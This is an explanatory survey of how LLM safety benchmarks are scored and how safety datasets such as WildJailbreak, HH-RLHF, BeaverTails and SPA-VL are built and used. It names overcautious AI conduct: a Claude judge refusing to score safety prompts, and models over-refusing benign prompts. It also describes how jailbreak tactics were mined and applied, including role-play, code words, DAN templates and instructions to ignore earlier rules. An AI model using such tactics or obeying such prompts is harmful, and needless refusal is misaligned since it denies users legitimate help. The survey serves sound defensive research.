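The wording of a judge's instructions can change the score even when the judge model stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to score the same answers from six models to HarmBench's 400 text prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending only on the wording, while GPT-4.1's share varied by 2.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 always ranked as the least safe, but some models in the middle changed places.

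Most of this variation came from the copyright prompts, where the harmful rate changed by 39.6 points. It changed by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Researchers who use HarmBench's own fingerprint check for copyright answers therefore avoid the largest source of variation. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is most accurate.

Judges also disagree more about some subjects than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models score the same answers. Their safety verdicts were fairly similar for requests about violence and other overt harms. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were far more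 lenient. A score on these topics therefore partly depends on the judge's standard for what models should be allowed to do.

### When the judge gives no score

A language model used as a judge can refuse to score an answer. Menezes and colleagues found this while using Claude to score answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability, with six safety prompts. Claude refused to score answers to two of the six, regardless of their content. The service reported each refusal as a normal response, not as an error, so the scoring program averaged the other four. The same thing had happened, unnoticed, in all eight of the project's earlier reports.

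The items missing from the score are unlikely to be a random sample, because a judge is most likely to refuse the most sensitive prompts. A model could fail these items without lowering its average. Menezes and colleagues now report the number of scored items beside each result and count the judge's refusals separately. Mu avoided the problem by using a judge model without safety restrictions.

A test can also shrink when a program cannot parse some of the judge's verdicts. Zhang discarded 4.6% of the judge's outputs for this reason and found that other ways of handling them led to the same main conclusions.

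### Several answers to one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jiang and colleagues therefore take $K$ answers to each prompt. With $s_i = 1$ if answer $i$ is safe and 0 if it is not, they define three measures:

$$\text{Safe@1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i$$

$$\text{ConsSafe@}K = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i \ge K/2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

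$$\text{Safe@}K = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if all } K \text{ answers are safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model gives five answers to a prompt and four are safe. Safe@1 is 4/5, or 0.8. ConsSafe@5 is 1 because at least half of the answers are safe, and Safe@5 is 0 because one is unsafe. The benchmark result for each metric is its average over all prompts.

How safe a model appears can depend on the measure. On 60 StrongREJECT prompts, DeepSeek's R1 scored 98.3% on ConsSafe@5, 93.7% on Safe@1 and 78.3% on Safe@5. Safe@5 is the most relevant to a user who can keep regenerating answers, since roughly one prompt in five produced at least one unsafe answer in five attempts.

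Safe@K is also the most sensitive to a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers at random, a perfectly safe model would have a Safe@5 of about 77% ($0.95^5$).

### Scoring the trace and the answer

Whether a harmful trace followed by a safe answer counts as a failure depends partly on who can read the trace. DeepSeek-R1 shows its traces to users, while OpenAI hides those of its o-series models. A single score for the whole output doesn't show whether the harm is in the trace or the answer, so Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard to label the R1 models' traces and answers separately.

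| Trace and answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongREJECT, 36.5% of the final answers were unsafe. If an unsafe reasoning trace also counts as a failure, the rate for the same outputs rises to 58.9%. Checking only the trace would miss some unsafe answers, since about 15% of those on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts followed a trace that Llama Guard had labelled safe.

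These figures depend on how accurately Llama Guard classifies reasoning traces. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on 5,000 outputs from reasoning models. The average F1 was 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for final answers and 66.3% for traces. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 63.1% on traces, and WildGuard dropped from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on traces. Most of the reference labels came from a vote among three large language models, so the scores mainly measure agreement with those models.

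Training a safety classifier on reasoning traces seems to improve its performance on them. *ReasoningShield* (2025) compares a classifier trained this way with GuardReasoner, which has the same base model and similar training methods. At 1 billion parameters, the classifier trained on traces had an average F1 of 87.5% on traces, compared with 78.7% for GuardReasoner. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version reached 80.6%, so the type of training data mattered more than size in this comparison.

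### One judge for filtering and scoring

Jiang and colleagues also used Llama Guard to build SafeChain, their training set for reasoning models. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard labelled all five of a model's responses to it as safe, and then trained on one of the five. They later used Llama Guard to score the models trained on this data.

Using Llama Guard both to filter the training data and to score the trained model is circular, and either kind of error it makes can raise the score. Suppose Llama Guard tends to miss harmful advice presented as fiction. Such responses pass the filter, the model learns to write more of them, and Llama Guard then labels them safe. Suppose it also wrongly flags harmless responses that mention weapons. The filter removes these, so the model learns to avoid a subject that would have lowered its score, without becoming any safer.

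The 88.2% accuracy figure may not hold for models trained on SafeChain, because Jiang and colleagues measured it on models that had not been. Training on filtered data could push a model towards responses that Llama Guard misjudges. A second judge would help only if it made different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, so human labels for a sample of the trained model's answers are a better check.

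### How much a small test can prove

Even with a perfect judge, a test with few prompts leaves a lot of room for failures. A model that fails on a share $p$ of all harmful requests has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of passing $n$ independent prompts without a failure. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

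For 100 prompts, the limit is the 3% used in the earlier SimpleSafetyTests example.

| Test with no failures | Prompts | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, small version | 60 | 4.9% |
| SimpleSafetyTests, or JailbreakBench's harmful requests | 100 | 3.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1.0% |
| SORRY-Bench, base prompts | 440 | 0.7% |

Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests would take almost 3,000 prompts without a single failure.

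Comparisons between models need large tests too. Menezes and colleagues used only 16 harmful prompts for their first model. A model that passes 15 of 16 has a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 99%, and one that passes 12 has an interval of roughly 50% to 90%, so the test can't reliably separate them. They used 218 prompts for the new model. Its safety rate was 97.2%, with an interval of 94.1% to 98.7%, well above the best competing model's interval of 64.3% to 76.3%.

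These intervals account only for the random choice of test prompts, and judging errors add to the uncertainty. If a judge catches 80% of harmful answers, finding none in 100 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. False alarms inflate low rates. If a model gives 10 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 50 harmless answers count as failures, and the reported ASR is close to 6% when the true rate is 1%.

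The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Near-duplicate prompts test the same request, so they make a test smaller than it looks. If 100 prompts contain only 50 different requests, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

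## What is in WildJailbreak, and what did training on it show?

WildJailbreak is a collection of about 262,000 prompts with answers, made for supervised fine-tuning. The Allen Institute for AI released it in June 2024 along with the dataset WildGuardMix and two models trained on WildJailbreak, as Dziri announced in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (2024). WildJailbreak was meant to supply adversarial prompts, which older training sets mostly lacked. *WildTeaming at Scale*, the paper that introduced it, sampled 500 prompts from each of three older collections and found about two disguising tricks per prompt, compared with more than six in prompts that real users had written to get around a chatbot's refusals.

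### Tactics from real conversations

The paper calls these tricks tactics. A tactic is one recognisable way of making a harmful request look acceptable or harder to notice, such as setting it in an invented story or giving the model a character to play. The researchers collected tactics in four steps:

1. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for single exchanges in which OpenAI's moderation service flagged the prompt or the answer.
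2. They gave the prompts to Tulu 2 7B, a lightly safety-trained model, and kept those that drew harmful answers according to Llama Guard. About 16,850 prompts remained.
3. They read about 200 of these and wrote definitions of 35 tactics.
4. They had GPT-4 go through all the prompts, separate each request from its disguise, and list the tactics, including any that were not among the 35.

The researchers used GPT-4 to find 105,438 uses of tactics. Many were the same idea in different words, so they grouped similar definitions into 5,688 distinct tactics. Invented scenarios were the most common kind, at 15.5% of uses.

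These tactics come from people who were not hired to attack a model, and they are more varied than those in earlier jailbreak collections. However, step 2 kept only prompts that worked on one weakly protected model, so some of the tactics may not work on a better-trained one.

### Four kinds of example

WildJailbreak crosses two distinctions: whether a prompt is harmful or benign, and whether it is direct or adversarial.

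| Kind | Examples | Who wrote the prompts | Answer, written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Refusal |
| Direct benign | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Helpful answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral 8×7B, from the direct harmful prompts | Refusal reused from the direct version |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | GPT-4 and Mixtral 8×7B, from the direct benign prompts | Helpful answer |

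To generate the direct harmful prompts, the researchers gave GPT-4 five handwritten examples for each of 13 risk categories, which fall under malicious uses, harmful language, misinformation and privacy. They then removed prompts that shared too much wording, along with any that their own classifier considered harmless. Not all the remaining prompts are clearly dangerous. One asks the model to say whether the user has a psychotic disorder, and a careful, limited answer might serve that person better than a refusal.

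The direct benign prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Some, such as a question about hacking through a jungle, follow the ten types in XSTest. Others raise a sensitive subject for a harmless reason, for example by asking how to avoid buying stolen art.

The researchers made the adversarial prompts by having the two models rewrite direct prompts using two to seven tactics, drawn at random from the 500 most common. They discarded harmful rewrites that no longer made the original request or were no longer harmful, and benign rewrites that had become harmful. One adversarial benign prompt asks why left-handed people might face disadvantages at work, but it uses code words and tells the model to ignore its earlier rules.

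Reusing the refusals avoided the risk that some of the "safe" training answers would be harmful. Depending on the version, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 44–61% of WildJailbreak's adversarial test prompts, so it could have done the same if it had answered the adversarial training prompts directly.

The adversarial benign prompts are there to stop a model from treating the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. In a training set where every adversarial prompt is harmful, refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak is always correct. In WildJailbreak, the disguise says almost nothing about harm:

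$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{adversarial})=\frac{82{,}728}{82{,}728+78{,}706}\approx 0.51$$

To do better than chance on these prompts, a model has to use something other than the disguise. It could use differences in wording rather than the meaning of the request. For example, the phrase "I want you" occurs 9,141 times in the adversarial harmful prompts and 3,424 times in the adversarial benign ones.

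The classifier that screened the prompts agreed with human labels on 90% of direct prompts and 81% of adversarial ones. The dataset therefore probably contains some harmless prompts paired with refusals and some harmful prompts paired with helpful answers.

### The test split

WildJailbreak also has a test set of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and a smaller number of adversarial benign ones. The harmful prompts are disguised versions of HarmBench's standard behaviors, which do not appear among the direct harmful training prompts. However, the disguises use the same 500 tactics and the same rewriting process as the training data.

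HarmBench has only 200 standard behaviors, so each one appears in the test about ten times on average, disguised in different ways. The test therefore contains far fewer distinct requests than prompts.

The test is also deliberately hard, because the researchers generated about 12,000 candidates, tried them on the weakest model from each of several families, and selected from those that succeeded at least once. ASR on this test therefore doesn't estimate how often disguised requests succeed in general. In 2024, the ASR was 14.8% for Llama 3 8B, 29.5–38.6% for four versions of GPT-4, and 76.2% for Mistral 7B. Tulu 2 scored between 60% and 64% at all three sizes, so the larger models were not much safer.

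The number of benign test prompts varies between sources. The paper gives 250 in its main text and 210 in its appendix. Its published refusal rates fit 250, since 54.4% of 250 is exactly 136. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports 210, and *Command-V* (2025) uses 221. At these sizes, one percentage point is only two or three answers.

### The 2024 training experiment

The researchers started from the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B. For general training data they used Tulu2Mix, a public collection of instructions and answers, but first removed its refusals, some of which went on to comply anyway. This left about 300,000 examples, to which they added 50,000 of each kind from WildJailbreak. They trained the model on all 500,000 examples twice.

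The researchers also trained versions on only some of the four kinds of data, and one on older, publicly available safety data. The table gives ASR on three tests and over-refusal rates on two. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreak templates shared online. The researchers combined these templates with HarmBench requests to make 300 test prompts.

| Training data | HarmBench, direct (ASR) | WildJailbreak, adversarial (ASR) | DAN (ASR) | WildJailbreak, adversarial benign (refused) | XSTest (refused) |
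|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8% | 60.4% | 49.7% | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Tulu2Mix without refusals | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| + older public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| **+ all four kinds** | **3.1%** | **1.7%** | **14.0%** | **1.6%** | **8.8%** |
| + both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| + both direct kinds | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
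| + direct harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| + both adversarial kinds | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| + adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

Adding all four kinds of WildJailbreak data cut ASR on HarmBench from 59.1% to 3.1%. The starting point was unusually high because the researchers had removed the refusals from Tulu2Mix. Compared with the original Tulu2Mix, ASR still fell sharply, from 20.8% to 3.1%.

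Both figures cover only HarmBench's standard behaviors. With contextual and copyright requests included, ASR fell from 54.4% to 9.1%. ASR on copyright requests fell least, from 33.8% to 20.0%.

The older public safety data did not help on direct requests. It consisted of DAN prompts and two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF. The researchers used the preferred answers in those two datasets as SFT targets, and they suspect this is why the data did not help, because the better of two answers may still be a poor one to imitate.

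### What each kind contributed

Training on direct prompts did very little to protect the model against disguised ones. After training on both kinds of direct prompts, the attack success rate was 1.9% on HarmBench but 57.5% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. Training on both kinds of adversarial prompts transferred better, though incompletely, lowering the rate on direct HarmBench requests from 59.1% to 20.8%.

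Leaving out the benign examples caused the over-refusal they were meant to prevent. The model trained only on the two kinds of harmful examples refused 54.4% of adversarial benign prompts, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on the full set. It also had the lowest attack success rate in the table on adversarial harmful prompts, at 0.2%.

XSTest barely shows this problem. The model that refused over half of the adversarial benign prompts refused 10.0% of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, only three more questions than the model trained on all four kinds of data. XSTest's questions are short and direct, so it can't show whether a model refuses long role-play prompts. It is also not a fully independent test, because GPT-4 wrote many of the direct benign training prompts to match XSTest's question types.

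The benign examples also seem to have made the model safer against jailbreaks from outside WildJailbreak. Adding adversarial benign prompts to adversarial harmful ones reduced ASR on DAN from 44.3% to 16.0%. Adding both kinds of benign prompts to both kinds of harmful prompts reduced it from 36.7% to 14.0%. A possible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful examples can learn to refuse based on the style of WildJailbreak's disguises, which doesn't help with prompts in another style. Benign examples in the same style would make it rely more on the request itself. The experiment did not test this directly, and the versions with benign prompts may also have had more training data overall.

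General ability changed little. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 35.0% to 33.0%, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within 0.2 points. The MT-Bench score, out of 10, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. This rise is probably noise, because the score varied between 5.86 and 6.29 with no clear trend as the researchers increased the safety data from 20,000 to 200,000 examples.

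### How much data was needed

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the amount of safety data. They used 150,000 general examples instead of 300,000 to save computing time, then added between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples, divided evenly among the four kinds.

| Safety examples | HarmBench, direct (ASR) | WildJailbreak, adversarial (ASR) | DAN (ASR) | WildJailbreak, adversarial benign (refused) |
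|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.6% |
| 40,000 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

The paper summarises both kinds of error in a "satisfactory response rate":

$$\text{satisfactory} = \frac{(1-\text{ASR}) + (1-\text{over-refusal rate})}{2}$$

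On WildJailbreak's adversarial test, this rate was 63.6% with no safety data, 90.9% with 2,000 examples and 97.3% with 60,000. The first 2,000 examples produced about four fifths of the total gain. The starting figure of 63.6% looks better than it is, because a model that answers everything would score 50%.

More data mainly helped in two other ways. The model's refusal rate on adversarial benign prompts fell from 8.8% with 2,000 examples to about 3% as the set grew. ASR on DAN kept falling until about 40,000 examples, well after the HarmBench results had levelled off. Differences further down the table, such as 12.3% versus 14.3% on DAN, are too small to interpret.

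The kind of training data mattered more than the amount. A model trained on 60,000 direct examples and no adversarial ones had an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.0% on WildJailbreak's adversarial test. A model trained on 2,000 examples of all four kinds, about 1,000 of them adversarial, had an ASR of 9.5%.

### How far the results reach

WildJailbreak's main adversarial test shares its tactics and rewriting process with the training data, so a low ASR on it shows that the model has learned to handle this kind of disguise but is weaker evidence about other kinds. DAN is a better check because its templates came from elsewhere. Compared with the general data without refusals, the full set reduced ASR by 98% on WildJailbreak's test and by 79% on DAN. The researchers used the original Tulu2Mix as the baseline, and against that, ASR on DAN fell from 49.7% to 14.0%. Much of the protection carried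 over to DAN, but the remaining ASR was about eight times as high as on WildJailbreak's test.

Another comparison supports the claim that the model learned something general. Adding DAN's own prompts to the general data lowered ASR on the DAN test to 27.3%, while training on WildJailbreak lowered it to 14.0% without using those prompts as training examples. DAN may still not be completely new to a model trained on WildJailbreak, because chatbot users could have pasted popular templates into the conversations from which the researchers mined their tactics.

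All three ASR tests in the table use requests from HarmBench: plain in the first, disguised by WildTeaming in the second and placed in DAN templates in the third. The experiment therefore tests new disguises much more thoroughly than new subjects. All three tests also use HarmBench's classifier as the judge, so any systematic error in it would affect all three columns.

Another weakness is that the prompts are machine-written. The researchers acknowledge that such prompts don't fully resemble those of real users and may carry over the style of the models that wrote them. They also note that the tactics are limited to those found in two collections of conversations.

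The ablations, which left out parts of the data, used only one base model, which is now old. The researchers also trained a 13-billion-parameter version on the full dataset and got similar results, with attack success rates of 2.5% on HarmBench and 10.7% on DAN.

As a partial check on a newer model, Gupta and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer each of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times. Their judges found no harmful answers to 2,607 of the prompts. These prompts, more than half of the sample, therefore exposed no weakness to correct in this model, though they could still help to train a model with no safety tuning.

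Fine-tuning on the hardest prompts then had much the same effect as on the smaller Llama model described earlier. ASR on WildJailbreak's test fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusals of adversarial benign prompts rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. When adversarial benign prompts were added to the training data, ASR was 5.1% and the refusal rate was 49.0%. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless prompts instead, as a control, raised refusals only to 32.4%, so the harmful prompts caused most of the increase.

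A newer model thus also needs benign examples, but they worked far less well than in 2024, when they brought refusals down to 1.6%. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Gupta and colleagues started with a chat model that already refused many of these prompts, used about 1,200 examples of each kind, and added no general training data. They also selected the hardest harmful prompts. When they used a random half of the usable prompts instead, refusals were lower, at 30.0%, but ASR was higher, at 7.9%.

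### WildGuardMix, the sister dataset

Unlike WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix is for training and testing WildGuard, the judge described earlier. It has about 87,000 training items and uses the same rewriting method and a similar list of risk categories. For many of its prompts, Rao and colleagues generated both a refusal and an answer that complies, so that WildGuard could learn to tell them apart. WildJailbreak has only one answer per prompt, for a chat model to imitate.

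The training part of WildGuardMix also includes prompts written by people, with 1,888 from real conversations and 9,491 annotator-written ones from older datasets. For the test part, three people labelled each of 1,725 prompts and answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether an answer was harmful. Even careful human labels of harm are therefore somewhat uncertain.

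WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix are easy to confuse, and they are not independent. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) warns that a model trained on WildGuardMix may do better on WildJailbreak's test because the prompts are similar in style.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

WildJailbreak has become a standard source of harmful prompts, and studies often use the prompts without the answers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) combined harmful requests from 13 public sources to study probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. WildJailbreak supplied 48,429 of the 69,454 requests, or 70%. A study with many sources can therefore still depend mostly on the kinds of requests GPT-4 produced as examples of harm in 2024.

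Researchers also use only part of the dataset. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) takes the adversarial harmful prompts, has the model being trained write several answers to each, and builds preference pairs from these. Command-V uses 10,000 adversarial prompts, both harmful and benign, to train small add-on modules that strengthen refusals in two Llama models. The choice of parts mattered in the 2024 ablations, where training on adversarial harmful prompts alone led to the highest over-refusal rate. Those ablations used SFT, however, and preference training may behave differently. SafeChain, a training set for reasoning models, also takes its prompts from WildJailbreak.

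Some studies make their own test sets from WildJailbreak. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise harmful prompts, using 36,000 of its prompts for training and 12,006 others for testing. The official test set has about 2,200 prompts, so two results labelled "WildJailbreak" may come from different prompts and measure different things.

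The adversarial benign prompts are also used to test for over-refusal. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses 105 of them and cautions that they don't represent what users normally ask.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) uses WildJailbreak to test reasoning models on "out-of-distribution" jailbreaks, meaning ones unlike the training data. Whether they are out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues included WildJailbreak in Olmo 3's training data and also report results on the WildJailbreak test split, so for Olmo 3 the split measures resistance to jailbreaks similar in style to those it was trained on.

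## What do safety preference pairs record, in text and with images?

WildJailbreak gives a model one answer to imitate, whereas a preference pair marks one of two answers as better. The meaning of that label depends on what the annotator had to judge. In the earlier therapy-notes example, the invented notes are more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user wanted, and the refusal is less harmful. An annotator who has to pick one answer must weigh helpfulness against harm, and the label doesn't record how. In another pair, the same label might mark the more detailed of two harmless answers.

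### HH-RLHF: one question at a time

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, is the oldest dataset described here. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. In the helpfulness part, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming part, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful reply, so the reply they rejected is the one to prefer in training.

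The paper reports about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, so about 27% of the data concerns safety. Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers deliberately let the workers use their own intuition to decide what was "helpful" or "harmful". On a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

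The two kinds of judgement often conflict. Bai and colleagues found that preference models, which predict the reply an annotator would choose, did much worse than chance on one kind of comparison when trained mainly on the other. A model trained on both could learn to prefer helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

Because workers chose the worse reply, the conversations drifted towards harm, and after the first turn the data contained few examples of a good response to a hostile user. Early models trained on it gave exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because a flat refusal is easy to learn and already scores well for harmlessness. They wanted models to explain what was wrong with a harmful request and perhaps talk the user out of it, which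 they call "hostage negotiation". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly corrected the exaggerated responses. They advise others to have workers choose the better reply.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF: two judgements per pair

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, collected both judgements for the same answers. They took opening questions mainly from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, the same source that ALERT uses, and had Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, write several answers to each. More than 70 college-educated crowdworkers then labelled the results in two stages:

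1. They checked each question and answer together against 14 harm categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. A pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A harmful question with a responsible answer can therefore count as safe.
2. They ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores danger, so detailed instructions for making an illegal drug rank high on it. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one.

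The larger version has 16,851 prompts, 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two qualities. On average, more than three workers labelled each question-answer pair, and 55% of the labels were "unsafe".

Workers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.7% of the time, but only 62.4% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 60.9% on which was less harmful. Random choices would agree about half the time. The rankings are therefore much noisier than the safety labels, and both comparisons were hard even though workers judged helpfulness and harm separately.

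PKU-SafeRLHF comes from the same group at Peking University and also judges helpfulness and safety separately. For the therapy-notes request, it would record the invented notes as more helpful and the refusal as safer, and give each answer a safety label. Developers can decide how to combine the judgements. The answers come from Alpaca models of several sizes. The set is large enough that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 50,000 examples from it for supervised fine-tuning and 10,000 prompts for preference training in *More is Less*.

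### One pair through the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses one label per pair. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, give its loss, which can be written for a single pair as

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The model in training assigns the two answers probabilities $p_\theta$. The reference model, a frozen copy from before training, assigns them probabilities $p_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities.

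In the therapy-notes pair, the refusal is preferred. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −60 and the invented notes −40, making the invented notes far more likely. At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If training then raises the refusal's log-probability to −50 and lowers that of the invented notes to −60, the refusal has gained 10 and the invented notes have lost 20, so the term in square brackets is 30. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a margin of 3, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(3) = 0.049$.

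The table compares this outcome (A) with two less welcome ones.

| | Log-probability of refusal | Log-probability of invented notes | Margin | Loss | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 | Invented notes |
| Outcome A | −50 | −60 | 3 | 0.049 | Refusal |
| Outcome B | −70 | −80 | 3 | 0.049 | Refusal |
| Outcome C | −52 | −42 | 1 | 0.313 | Invented notes |

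Outcome B has the same loss as A, although the refusal is now less likely than before training. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which nobody has judged. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. In outcome C, the margin is positive, so training software counts the pair as correctly learned, but the model still gives the harmful answer a much higher probability than the refusal. The loss measures change relative to the reference model, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will write the preferred answer.

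### The constrained objective of Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF is a method for using the two judgements separately. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended it to vision-language models. It trains a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $C$ on the safety comparisons. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, so that a positive cost means unsafe and a negative one means safe. Reinforcement learning then aims for

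$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0$$

In words, the model should be as helpful as possible among answers that are safe. In practice, the method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the model's answers. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

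Suppose the refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1, and the invented notes have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. With $\lambda = 0$, the invented notes score 3 and the refusal scores 0.5, so the invented notes rank higher. With $\lambda = 1$, the refusal scores $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ and the invented notes score $3 - 2 = 1$, so the refusal ranks higher. Here $\lambda$ sets the trade-off during training, whereas with a single "better" label the annotator would already have set it when choosing between the responses.

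The penalty is weaker than the original constraint because it limits the average cost, not the cost of each answer. With the costs in this example, a model could invent notes a third of the time, refuse the rest of the time, and still have an average cost of 0.

### SPA-VL: pairs with images

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers built the dataset automatically. They searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images, for pictures matching 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini then wrote three prompts for most images: a simple question, a harder question, and a harder prompt phrased as a statement. Twelve vision-language models answered them. For each prompt, the researchers drew two answers from models with different safety ratings, and GPT-4V chose the better one for harmlessness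 and helpfulness combined. GPT-4V judged every pair twice, once in each order, to reduce any bias towards the first answer.

People agreed with GPT-4V's choices 94–98% of the time on samples of 530 pairs for each type of prompt, far more often than people agreed with each other in BeaverTails. This may be because the researchers chose answers that differed in safety, which makes comparisons easier.

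All the images relate to some kind of harm, but a safety classifier rated only 49% of the training questions as unsafe. It rated 11.7% of the preferred answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on different amounts of this data. The table shows the share of harmful answers after DPO. MM-SafetyBench combines harmful questions with images, and HarmEval is SPA-VL's own test of 265 questions.

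| Training pairs (approximate) | AdvBench, direct | MM-SafetyBench, average | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 20.5% | 44.2% |
| 100 | 97.9% | 19.9% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 91.5% | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| 5,000 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 90,000 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Most of the improvement on AdvBench came as the training set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 pairs. AdvBench has no images, so training on image pairs also changed how the model responds to text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, gave similar results with 90,000 pairs. Two other vision-language models also improved with DPO, although they started with fewer failures.

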